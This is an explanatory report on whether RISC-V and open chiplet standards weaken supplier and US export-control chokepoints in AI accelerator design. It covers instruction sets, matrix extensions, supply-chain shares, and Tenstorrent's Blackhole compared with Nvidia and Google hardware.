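# RISC-V, open chiplet standards and control over AI chip design

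## What an AI chip designer needs, and which suppliers can be cut off

RISC-V is a free instruction set for computer processors, and Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for the link between separately made chips that share one package. No single company owns either. They matter to AI policy because the chips that train and run large AI models come from a small number of suppliers, and since 2022 the United States has used its legal power over them to limit what China can buy. If a free standard could replace something that a supplier or a government can now withhold, many new firms, including Chinese ones, could design competitive AI chips without anyone's permission. How likely this is depends first on how much of an AI chip the two standards cover.

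The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. This arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Accelerators include Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), as well as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

### From an idea to a product

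A new company that wants to sell an accelerator must first choose an instruction set architecture (ISA), the specification of the commands that a processor executes. Programmers compile software, or translate it into those commands, and a program compiled for one ISA will not run directly on a chip that uses another. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three leading ISAs: x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD; Arm, from the British company Arm; and RISC-V. An ISA is only a document, and the processor design that follows it, called an implementation, may be proprietary even where the ISA is free. A company's sensitive know-how is in the implementation, as CSIS points out, and joining in the work on RISC-V does not oblige anyone to share it.

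Most chip companies license some of their circuits as ready-made designs called IP cores. Some are processors, and others are interfaces, which carry data between the chip and its memory, neighbouring chips or the network. Worldwide sales of these designs were $8.5 billion in 2024, according to *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (Esteve, 2025). Arm had 44% of sales and the American firm Synopsys 23%; together with Cadence and Alphawave, they had 75%. Arm mostly sells processors, while the other three lead in interfaces and aim them at data-centre chips. For an accelerator, interfaces are probably harder to do without than processors. A newcomer can design its own arithmetic units, but its chip still has to exchange data with other companies' memory and network equipment.

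A designer also needs electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing and checking chips. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) describes the sequence. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do. A synthesis tool turns the code into a network of logic gates, and a place-and-route tool then positions the gates and the billions of wires between them, which takes two to three months of repeated attempts. Sign-off tools check timing and power. A last set of tools checks the layout against the manufacturer's design rules, which number more than 25,000 for 3-nanometre chips. The whole job takes 12 to 24 months. About 65% of that time goes into verification, because a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip costs $50–100 million and adds a delay of 6 to 12 months. Sending the finished design for manufacture is called tape-out.

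It goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all chips, including cheap ones, so they understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3-nanometre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Foundries depend on machines from American, Japanese and Dutch companies.

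An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it in the same package. Without it, the arithmetic units would spend much of their time waiting for data. Three companies share the market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, by the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). HBM is a precedent for an open standard with few manufacturers, since the memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, publishes its specification.

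Leading accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging process, which places the logic die and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. Many designers now also split the logic into chiplets, small dies that work together as one chip, and the UCIe standard specifies how these dies exchange data. As packages grow, a single sheet of silicon becomes too hard to make, so TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, embeds small silicon bridges where dense wiring is needed. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts that CoWoS-L will remain the main packaging for AI chips until 2028, despite competition from Intel's EMIB-T, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*.

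The finished chip is useless without software: compilers, libraries of mathematical routines and tools for finding faults. Nvidia builds its own software, CUDA, for its GPUs. TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026) credits Nvidia's record revenue in 2025 partly to this "computing ecosystem". A newcomer has to write a replacement for CUDA rather than buy it from a supplier, and then persuade customers to move their work across.

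| Input | Main suppliers | Governments with legal power over them | Open substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Intel and AMD (x86), Arm; in-house for most accelerators | United States, Britain | Yes, RISC-V |
| Processor IP cores | Arm | Britain; United States for some technology | In part: some RISC-V cores are open, many are proprietary |
| Interface IP cores | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | United States, Britain | In part: UCIe and similar standards are open, but good circuits mostly are not |
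| EDA tools | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Not for the most advanced chips |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China; United States through machines and software | No |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | No: the specification is open, the manufacture is not |
| Packaging | TSMC, Intel, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | No: UCIe covers the link between dies, not the assembly |
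| Software | Nvidia (CUDA) | United States | In part: open frameworks exist, but each new chip needs its own compiler and libraries |

The United States appears in every row, including those where the factories stand in Asia. Part of the reason is a set of foreign direct product rules, under which it claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended them in December 2024. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls.)

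### Chokepoints and dilution

A chokepoint is an input that a government can deny to others by directing the suppliers. The input must have few suppliers, customers must be unable to replace those suppliers quickly, and the government must have power over all of them, or over enough of them that the rest cannot fill the gap.

A few companies supply most of the electronic design automation (EDA) tools that chip designers need, and the US government can restrict their sales. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had 74% of the world market in 2024 and, by one estimate, more than 80% of the Chinese market. Kundojjala and colleagues put the world figure above 85%, counting Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. Replacing these tools is slow because each one feeds the next, so a team that changes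 its synthesis tool must redo every later step. Foundries also dictate which sign-off tools they accept. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) describes how the US Commerce Department told all three companies, including Germany's Siemens, in May 2025 to stop selling to China without a licence. The department lifted the restriction that July.

Software, by contrast, looks like a weak chokepoint against chip designers. CUDA is a barrier to entry because Nvidia's lead is large and customers are slow to leave, but a rival chip needs its own software anyway, so a ban on CUDA would deprive the rival's designers of very little.

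Dilution is the weakening of a chokepoint as substitutes or new suppliers appear. Counting suppliers can mislead, because a new supplier weakens a control only if it is beyond the controlling government's reach and can deliver a good enough product in quantity. In HBM, SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, but Samsung, which is also South Korean, took up the difference. In packaging, *Tech Forum 2025* carried a projection that suppliers other than TSMC would hold 31% of CoWoS-class capacity by the end of 2026, up from 26% two years earlier. Most of the alternatives it names are Taiwanese or American. The one that bears on dilution is SJSemi, which serves demand inside China.

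*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of roughly 450,000 Nvidia H200 accelerators in 2026. That is substantial, but well short of the millions of chips for which China's AI companies have expressed demand. A shortage can also shut out a newcomer without any government involvement. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. A start-up with a good design may therefore find a foundry to make its dies but no supplier with the capacity to package them.

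### Host processor and accelerator

Much of the argument about RISC-V fails to distinguish between two kinds of processor in the same server. The host processor is a CPU, a general-purpose chip that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators, which do the matrix arithmetic.

Customers care a great deal about the host's ISA because their operating systems and decades of other software are built for x86 or Arm. They care much less about the accelerator's ISA, since AI programmers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch and the chip maker's own compiler translates their code into the chip's instructions. The chip maker can therefore invent an ISA and change it in the next generation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's and AMD's typically use an in-house ISA,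 whereas CPU designers usually license one. Because US controls target AI chips, CSET thought it "not immediately obvious" how an ISA for general computing could undermine the controls. A firm that never paid Arm or Intel for its accelerator's ISA has no licence to replace, so adopting RISC-V would at most save it the work of inventing and maintaining its own ISA.

Accelerators commonly contain small general-purpose cores that schedule the work, and some designers attach the arithmetic units to RISC-V cores. A "RISC-V AI chip" may therefore be a host processor that can run some AI programs, an accelerator with a RISC-V controller, or an accelerator whose main arithmetic is controlled by RISC-V instructions. RISC-V is central to the accelerator only in the third case.

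BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing rate weighted by the bit length of the operations, and a fast enough CPU could also cross the export-control threshold. CSET expects ordinary phone and computer processors to do so eventually, because BIS does not intend to loosen the limit. A free CPU instruction set would then matter directly to the controls.

### US controls since October 2022

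In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it extended the chip rule to companies with headquarters in any country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate, and gave foundries new warning signs to look for, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS loosened its policy in January 2026, when it replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip with case-by-case review. In November it restricted the use of controlled chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. It also tightened a rule for foundries and packagers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. They must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre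 chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status, and they now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

### Three claims

People who hope or fear that RISC-V and UCIe will open up the chip industry tend to make three claims together, but each claim needs its own evidence.

1. **Open standards let more firms enter.** CSIS consider a cheap, customisable ISA attractive to smaller firms in particular. The saving has to be large enough to matter beside the other bills, however. The set of masks from which a foundry prints one leading-edge chip costs about $40 million, by the figures of Kundojjala and colleagues, and no open standard reduces it.

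2. **Open standards make the entrants competitive.** An accelerator competes on speed, price, software and the number that its maker can deliver. Khawam judges Huawei's Ascend accelerators to be well behind Nvidia's in both performance and manufacturing scale. If the factories account for most of that gap, a better instruction set will not close it.

3. **Open standards weaken controls.** Members of the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this case about RISC-V in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in November 2023. It does not follow from the first claim, since a hundred new designers who all send their chips to TSMC remain within reach of the same rules. Nor does it require a hundred: one capable Chinese designer with a Chinese foundry, Chinese memory and enough of both would do.

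## How RISC-V works and what a free instruction set gives a designer

The instruction set is the only input to an AI chip that already has a complete free substitute. Krste Asanović, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in May 2010 with graduate students Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman. David Patterson, who directed their laboratory, had led Berkeley's earlier work on reduced instruction set computers (RISC), which use only simple instructions so that the processor can run each one quickly. The V in the name marks RISC-V as the fifth of Berkeley's RISC designs.

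RISC-V International, the association that maintains the standard, points out that the team filed no patents because the instruction set used decades-old ideas and no new technology. A government therefore has no patent owner it could order to withhold the instruction set, although the internal design of a particular processor may still infringe patents. The laboratory's main sponsors were Intel and Microsoft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for some of the early processor designs and played a significant part in later development, but did not fund the definition of the instruction set.

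The team published its first manual in May 2011. Other universities took little notice because they wanted to teach what industry used. Companies showed interest first, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026). Asanović and Patterson argued in a 2014 paper that instruction sets should be free. The team expected a small academic crowd at its January 2015 workshop, but 40 companies came. Later that year, 36 founding members launched the RISC-V Foundation. In 2016, Nvidia announced that it would use RISC-V to replace the proprietary control cores inside its GPUs, which handle jobs such as power management. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024.

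### The move to Switzerland

Accounts date the Foundation's move from Delaware to Switzerland to either late 2019 or March 2020. The earlier date refers to the announcement. Design & Reuse's *RISC-V Foundation moves to Switzerland* (2019) reported the plan that November. The new association adopted its statutes on 30 January 2020 and entered the Zurich commercial register on 6 March, according to the Handelsregister des Kantons Zürich (2020). RISC-V International also gives March 2020 as its incorporation date.

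Several foreign members had worried about possible US trade curbs, according to *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. The association says the move circumvented no existing restriction and only reduced uncertainty, which seems fair. The seven people the register first listed as authorized to sign for the association were all US citizens, and American companies that contribute to RISC-V still have to obey US export law wherever the association is based.

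The Foundation had 325 members when it announced the move. All About Circuits later put membership at more than 4,500 in 70 countries, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the association made joining easier in 2020. Moore (2026), in slides for RISC-V International, reports that members are split equally among Asia, the Americas and Europe. Members write specifications in task groups. A technical steering committee then approves each one, and the board of directors ratifies it. In September 2025, the association won a ballot that allows it to submit its specifications to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

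### A small base and optional extensions

A standard RISC-V instruction is 32 bits long. Seven of those bits, the opcode, identify the instruction's family. The others specify the exact operation and the registers it uses, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The base instruction set for 64-bit processors, RV64I, has only about 50 instructions. They load and store numbers, add and compare them, and jump to another point in the program. Multiplication, floating-point arithmetic and the instructions that let several cores share memory safely are optional extensions, so the maker of a tiny controller can leave out the ones it does not need.

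The specification also sets aside some opcodes for private use. Future standard extensions will avoid them, so a company can define its own instructions there without a later standard giving the same bits another meaning. The company needs no one's permission and does not have to publish what it adds. However, according to RISC-V International, only members may use the trademark, and a processor with modifications outside this framework cannot be called RISC-V.

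The vector extension is the most important ratified extension for AI. RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions* dates its ratification to November 2021. A vector register holds several numbers, and one instruction operates on all of them. Many older designs fix the register's length in the instruction set, so software needs rewriting when a wider chip appears. A RISC-V program can instead check, on each pass through a loop, how many numbers the processor can take. The same compiled program then runs on chips with 128-bit or 1,024-bit registers.

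### One calculation written three ways

A dot product takes two lists of numbers, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results. Matrix multiplication consists of many dot products, one for each cell of the answer. Suppose each list has 1,024 floating-point numbers of 32 bits each.

In scalar code, which handles one pair at a time, the loop has six instructions. Two load a number from each list, one multiplies them and adds the product to a running total, two advance to the next position in each list, and one jumps back to the start. For 1,024 pairs the processor executes 6,144 instructions, and only a sixth of them multiply a pair and add the product to the total.

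With 256-bit vector registers, the processor handles eight pairs at once. The loop now has nine instructions, because it must also check how many numbers the hardware can take and count those remaining. But it runs only 128 times, for a total of 1,152 instructions, plus a few to combine eight partial totals at the end. On a chip with 1,024-bit registers, the same compiled code needs 288. The time saved may be smaller than these counts suggest, since a cheap chip can take several clock cycles to execute one vector instruction.

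Vector code is harder for compilers to generate. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, so compilers generally do not vectorise such a sum unless the programmer allows it. Programmers can also call the vector instructions directly from C, through an interface that RISC-V International ratified in April 2025.

A matrix instruction is useful when many dot products share the same data, as they do in a neural network, but it would be wasted on a single dot product. *AME-PIM* (2026) describes a proposal from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, that adds four tile registers, each of which holds a small grid of input numbers, and four accumulation registers for the partial sums. Multiplying each of eight lists by each of eight others, for example, means computing 64 dot products. If a tile holds eight rows of eight numbers, one instruction performs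 512 multiplications and adds the results to 64 running totals. The full calculation takes 128 passes, each with two tile loads, one matrix multiplication, two instructions to advance to the next tiles, and a jump.

| Code for all 64 dot products | Instructions executed | Numbers loaded | Where the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 393,216 | 131,072 | Any RISC-V processor with floating point |
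| Vector, 256-bit registers | 73,728 | 131,072 | Any RISC-V processor with the vector extension |
| Matrix, 8 × 8 tiles | 768 | 16,384 | Only processors with this matrix extension |

The counts leave out the set-up and the final steps. They also somewhat overstate the matrix version's advantage, because well-written vector code would keep some numbers in registers and reuse them. Even so, the number of loads deserves as much attention as the number of instructions. Fetching numbers from memory usually takes more time and energy than multiplying them, and the matrix version fetches each number once instead of eight times.

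To finish the matrix version of the instruction in one clock cycle, the chip needs 512 multipliers and enough wiring to feed them, and the instruction set supplies neither. Someone must also add the new instructions to the assembler and compiler, then write library routines that cut large matrices into tiles of the right size. *Enabling RISC-V Vector Code Generation in MLIR through Custom xDSL Lowerings* (2026) describes how such libraries work. An outer set of loops cuts the matrices into panels that fit the chip's caches, and a small inner routine updates one tile of the result at a time. The inner routine depends closely on the hardware, and its tile size must be chosen carefully even with the standard vector extension.

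A company that uses private instructions may have to repeat part of this work for its next product. SpacemiT, a Chinese chip company, has two processors that implement different subsets of its matrix instructions. In June 2026 it proposed a separate addition to the standard RISC-V programming tools for each, according to binutils Newspaper's *RISC-V* (2026).

### No standard matrix extension yet

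RISC-V's members are working on three designs for standard matrix instructions, which differ mainly in where they keep the numbers.

- The Integrated Matrix Extension (IME) stores matrices in the existing vector registers. This adds the least hardware and suits processors that already have vector units.
- The Vector Matrix Extension (VME) takes two vectors, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds the results to a separate accumulator.
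- The Attached Matrix Extension (AME) has its own tile registers and its own path to memory, much as in the example above. It can work without the vector extension, so a designer could build a cheap accelerator around it.

In November 2025 the association's architecture review committee approved a more modest option, two families of dot-product instructions that use the vector registers. SemiWiki reports that the batch version computes eight dot products per instruction. With 1,024-bit registers and 8-bit inputs, each instruction performs about a thousand multiplications and writes only 256 bits of results.

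None of the three matrix designs is close to final. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records that the AME group approved a package of instructions by 17 votes to 1 in September 2025, but in December withdrew a vote on which number formats to support, to look for a more flexible scheme. The VME group received its charter only in February 2026. In July the steering committee gave the AME group another year, and RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* shows that, as of August, the committee had sent the board no matrix specification in 2026. LLVM (2026), the open compiler project on which many chip companies build, still labelled its support for the integrated instructions experimental in May. Intel, Arm and IBM already have matrix instructions in their CPU product lines.

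The delay has a technical cause as well as a procedural one. According to a summary by Jon Peddie Research, a senior SiFive architect concluded that no single extension suits every workload, because the best choice depends on memory bandwidth, caches and how many requests the chip processes together. xpu.pub (2024) went further and questioned how much standardisation would achieve. Tenstorrent, Meta and Untether all use RISC-V cores in their AI chips, but in different ways.

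An accelerator maker can tolerate the lack of a standard for matrix instructions because its customers never see them. But if it invents its own, RISC-V gives it only the general-purpose software free, such as Linux, compilers and debuggers, and not the tuned routines for its matrix hardware, which matter most.

Asanović, now the association's chief architect, writes in its annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. He is well placed to know, but he is not neutral. Even if he is right, many of those projects may use RISC-V cores only as controllers.

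### Fragmentation and the RVA23 profile

Because designers can add and omit instructions, two chips can both follow the RISC-V specification and yet be unable to run the same program, a problem engineers call fragmentation. It does little harm in a disk controller, whose maker writes all the software. It is a severe problem in a server, because the customer expects to install an ordinary operating system and run programs that other people compiled.

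RISC-V International defines profiles, which are lists of extensions that a chip must include to claim compatibility. Without them, an operating system vendor that wanted to support every chip could rely on little more than RV64G, the base instruction set plus a few common extensions, which Electronic Design's *RISC-V RVA23* calls too small a set. The RVA23 profile requires many more extensions, including the vector extension and hardware support for hypervisors. Cloud companies depend on hypervisors to run several operating systems on one server. RISC-V International announced the final version of RVA23 on 21 October 2024 in *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard*.

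Software companies responded quickly. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, said it would now build only for RVA23. In 2025 Nvidia announced it was bringing CUDA to RISC-V, and its vice-president Frans Sijstermans, one of the seven signatories in the Zurich register, told the association, "We wouldn't have considered this without RVA23." Nvidia's work lets a RISC-V host processor send jobs to an Nvidia GPU, but it does not let CUDA programs run on another company's RISC-V accelerator. It therefore helps makers of host processors and may increase sales of Nvidia GPUs.

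Hardware took longer, but two years after ratification, De Vile (2026) wrote in *V Questions with… RISC-V HPC Heavyweights Doug Norton and Dr. Nick Brown* that a number of vendors had taped out server-grade RVA23 chips. By then the association had also ratified a Server Platform specification, which covers the firmware and hardware that an operating system expects to find. The chips and the specification make it plausible that a customer could soon replace one company's RISC-V host with another's and keep the software, as Arm customers have been able to do for years.

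RVA23 contains no matrix instructions, so it does not standardize them for AI accelerators. Fan and Chen, of the Chinese company Stream Computing, say fragmentation in RISC-V AI chips led their firm to start an open matrix instruction set in 2021. The company submitted a first version to RISC-V International in 2022 and began talks with Alibaba's DAMO Academy about a joint approach in 2023. SpacemiT has its own instructions and SiFive has proprietary ones, so there are now several incompatible designs, each backed by a company with a reason to defend it. Supporters of a late standard will have to persuade these companies to abandon software that already works.

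The association also cannot force anyone to follow a profile. Its main sanction is to deny use of the trademark, which matters to a company that sells chips to the public but very little to one that designs accelerators for its own data centres.

### What a designer still has to build or buy

The specification is free, but the association warns that anyone who wants a processor will need further intellectual property, which may carry a fee. The specification cannot run programs, and the association compares it to a dictionary, which only defines words.

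Most of the expense of designing a processor lies in making it fast and making sure it is correct. Speed depends on how well the processor predicts which way a program will branch, how many instructions it works on at once, how its caches are arranged, and how good the foundry's transistors are, none of which the specification covers. Correctness depends on verification, which is the largest part of the work on an advanced chip. Engineers run enormous numbers of test programs on a simulation of the design and compare the result of each instruction with a reference model. Free tools can do part of this work. *Martin Fink's Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'* (De Vile, 2026) describes one that automatically checks a core's completed instructions against the specification. Such a tool can find an error, but an engineer still has to write the tests that trigger it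 and then fix the design.

RISC-V founders Asanović, Lee and Waterman started SiFive to make custom chips for customers, but the work was far harder than they had expected, so they turned to licensing ready-made cores instead. Between 2015 and 2019, many of the companies that RISC-V had attracted also found the work harder than expected and began to pay for cores that someone else had verified.

A designer who does not want to write a core from scratch can license a well-tested one from Arm, with mature software. But the designer normally pays an initial fee and a royalty on each chip, has little freedom to change the instructions, and depends on a single British company for the next generation. Chip companies paid Arm about $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Esteve's market figures.

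Licensing a RISC-V core from a company such as SiFive or Taiwan's Andes is a similar transaction. The core is proprietary and costs money, but several companies compete to sell one. The buyer can often add its own instructions, but must then verify part of the design again. The choice of fast cores may be narrowing as large American companies buy the start-ups that design them. Qualcomm acquired Ventana, which designed server processors, in December 2025, and Rivos had joined Meta by the following February, according to RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026).

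The cheapest option is to download an open design. OpenHW, a non-profit group, offers a family called CORE-V, and the VeeR cores derive from processors that Western Digital built for its solid-state drives. De Vile calls this the path of least resistance to a chip that works as intended. He is probably right for a small controller inside an accelerator, because these designs have already been used commercially. Open designs for a host processor that competes with Arm's or Intel's best are much harder to find, although China's XiangShan project is trying to provide one. A designer who uses an open core also has no supplier to call when something goes wrong.

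Sellers of cores negotiate most fees in private, so it is hard to establish how much money each course saves. The savings may not matter much for an advanced accelerator, since free cores save only the licence fees for the host or the controllers. A company that makes cheap chips in large numbers has far more to gain, because it would otherwise pay a share of every sale in royalties.

The US government can use export controls to stop SiFive from supplying a Chinese customer at least as easily as it can stop Arm. But a customer that loses an American RISC-V core can look for a Taiwanese or Chinese replacement, and if both cores follow RVA23, most of its software should run unchanged. If it loses an Arm core, it must move its software to another instruction set, because it has nowhere else to buy a compatible core.

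## AI accelerators built with RISC-V outside China

Outside China, the best-documented AI accelerator built around RISC-V is Tenstorrent's Blackhole. The company began in Toronto in March 2016 and moved to the United States in November 2023, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Tenstorrent makes its big play*. Jim Keller, its chief executive since January 2023, previously helped design processors at Apple, AMD, Intel and Tesla. Tenstorrent sells Blackhole on cards, in workstations and in Galaxy, a data-centre server with 32 of the chips. It also publishes its software and detailed hardware descriptions, so outsiders can see what RISC-V is used for in the chip.

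### How Blackhole divides the work

Most of a Blackhole chip is a grid of identical units called Tensix cores. The full design has 140, but chip makers commonly disable some units so they can still use chips with defects. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) uses a Blackhole with 120. Each Tensix core has 1.5 megabytes of memory, a matrix unit, a vector unit and five small RISC-V processors, which Tenstorrent calls baby cores. One chip therefore has about 600 baby cores, and a Galaxy server has more than 19,000.

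The baby cores are very simple processors that start one 32-bit instruction at a time. "They perform none of a model's arithmetic," write Moritz and Dong (2026), in *Libtt*, which describes software they built to run programs for Google's TPU on Tenstorrent chips. A matrix multiplication goes through these steps:

1. The host processor compiles small C++ programs with a RISC-V compiler and puts commands in a queue. Two programs that run permanently on the chip read the queue and start the Tensix cores.
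2. In each Tensix core, one baby core copies tiles, which are blocks of 32 by 32 numbers, from the card's main memory into local memory.
3. Another baby core directs a circuit called the unpacker, which loads the tiles into the matrix unit's input registers.
4. Another sends the matrix unit its instructions. Each instruction multiplies an 8-by-16 block by a 16-by-16 block, which takes 2,048 multiplications and as many additions. The unit can start one such instruction in every clock cycle, and a pair of full tiles needs 16.
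5. Another directs the packer, which writes the results back to local memory.
6. The last baby core sends the results to main memory or to a different Tensix core.

These stages overlap, so new tiles arrive while the matrix unit works on the current ones. A baby core that did the multiplications itself, at one per cycle, would need 32,768 cycles for a pair of tiles instead of 16. The chip's advertised speed comes entirely from the matrix units and is high enough for US export thresholds to matter. The 140 units each perform 4,096 operations per cycle at 1.35 billion cycles per second, which gives the 774 trillion 8-bit operations per second listed in a 2025 Tenstorrent slide presentation.

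The matrix unit executes Tenstorrent's own instructions, which are not part of RISC-V. Tenstorrent added a custom instruction to the baby cores to pass these instructions to the matrix unit. Arm's ordinary licensees largely lack the freedom to make such additions. The custom instruction is probably a convenience rather than a necessity, however. Brown and Arshad explain that the baby cores can also control the matrix unit by writing to special memory addresses, which a processor with any ISA could do.

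The main benefit Tenstorrent gets from RISC-V here is a ready-made compiler. Libtt includes a copy of GCC, which is free and already supports RISC-V. GCC also supports Arm, so Tenstorrent would have had the same benefit with Arm, but it would have had to pay for a licence.

Blackhole also contains 16 larger RISC-V cores, the X280, which Tenstorrent bought from SiFive even though it designs its own processors. Customers care most about the ISA in the server's host CPU, and Galaxy's is still an AMD EPYC, an x86 chip, according to the specifications in Tenstorrent's *Run Anything, Fast*. Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, writes instead that the company's systems run on its own RISC-V CPU, Ascalon.

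### Galaxy beside an Nvidia rack

Tenstorrent began general sales of Galaxy on 28 April 2026 at a starting price of $110,000, according to Tenstorrent (2026). The company has since raised the list price to $160,000.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, is a reasonable comparison because independent analysts have tested it in detail. Its successor, Vera Rubin, has considerably more memory bandwidth per GPU, so using the older rack makes Tenstorrent look slightly better. Nvidia's figures below are from its own specifications, except the power figure, which is approximate.

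| Measure | Galaxy Blackhole | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 72 |
| Manufacturing process | 6 nm | TSMC 4 nm class |
| Memory | 1 TB of GDDR6 | about 20 TB of HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 16 TB/s (0.5 per chip) | 576 TB/s (8 per chip) |
| 8-bit arithmetic, quadrillion operations per second | 23 (0.7 per chip) | 360 (5 per chip) |
| Maximum power, standard configuration | 12 kW | about 140 kW |
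| Host processor | AMD EPYC (x86) | Nvidia Grace (Arm) |
| Price | $110,000 at launch, later $160,000 | no public list price |

One Nvidia GPU has about seven times the arithmetic rate of a Blackhole chip and 16 times the memory bandwidth. Tenstorrent's arithmetic figure is a peak rate for a compact format in which 16 neighbouring numbers share an exponent. The 2025 slides list 387 trillion operations per second for each chip in that format, about half the rate implied by the Galaxy figure. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, the matrix unit needs two to four equally long passes to use nearly all the bits.

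Tenstorrent should have the advantage on price. In an example about the GB200 NVL72, the GB300 rack's predecessor, Nvidia assumed an investment of $5 million. The two racks have the same bandwidth and 8-bit rate, so at that price a million dollars would buy 115 TB/s of bandwidth and 72 quadrillion operations per second. A million dollars' worth of Galaxy servers provided 145 TB/s and 209 quadrillion operations per second at the launch price. After the price rose to $160,000 per server, the same money bought 100 TB/s and 144 quadrillion. The increase removed Tenstorrent's lead in bandwidth per dollar but left it with about twice as much arithmetic per dollar. Outside estimates of the Nvidia rack's price have often been lower, at $3–4 million, which would make Tenstorrent's position worse. Nvidia's rack also has about three times the bandwidth per kilowatt.

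The choice of memory matters more for the supply of accelerators than the choice of ISA. Tenstorrent's Blackhole uses GDDR6, the memory found on gaming graphics cards, which sits on the circuit board beside the processor. Blackhole therefore needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging, and Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed almost all of the supply of both in 2025. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent’s Galaxy Blackhole* attributes the choice of GDDR6, along with Ethernet links and air cooling, to a wish for lower costs. GDDR6 provides less bandwidth than HBM, which limits how fast a language model can answer. Avoiding HBM also only partly reduces Tenstorrent's dependence on HBM suppliers, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make GDDR6 too.

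### Measured speed

A chip running an ordinary language model has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 8 GB of weights in 8-bit form. A Blackhole chip with 512 GB/s of bandwidth could therefore produce at most about 64 tokens per second for a single user. Moritz and Dong measured 44 tokens per second, roughly 70% of that maximum.

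Google's TPU v6e, an accelerator from 2024 with 3.2 times Blackhole's bandwidth, produced 131 tokens per second running the same server program. Across three models, the TPU was 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast for a single user, so Blackhole used its bandwidth about as well as the TPU did. With 16 simultaneous requests, the TPU was 5.7 times as fast on one of the models. The testers wrote the software they were testing and had an interest in good results, which makes the unfavourable figures more credible.

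Four Blackhole chips ran Qwen3-8B only 2.65 times as fast as one, because the chips share the reading of weights but not all the smaller jobs between readings. Software also made a large difference. On a single chip, Moritz and Dong's faster set-up ran Qwen3.5-9B at 43 tokens per second, compared with 22 for Tenstorrent's own software, although the two set-ups stored the weights in somewhat different formats.

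For very large models, the main Blackhole results come from Tenstorrent itself.

| Hardware | Model | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Blackhole | Qwen3-8B | 44 tokens/s for one user; 408 in total for 16 requests | Moritz and Dong |
| 1 Google TPU v6e | Qwen3-8B | 131 tokens/s for one user; 1,270 in total for 16 requests | Moritz and Dong |
| 16 Galaxy servers | DeepSeek-R1 | up to 350 tokens/s per user or slightly more | Tenstorrent |
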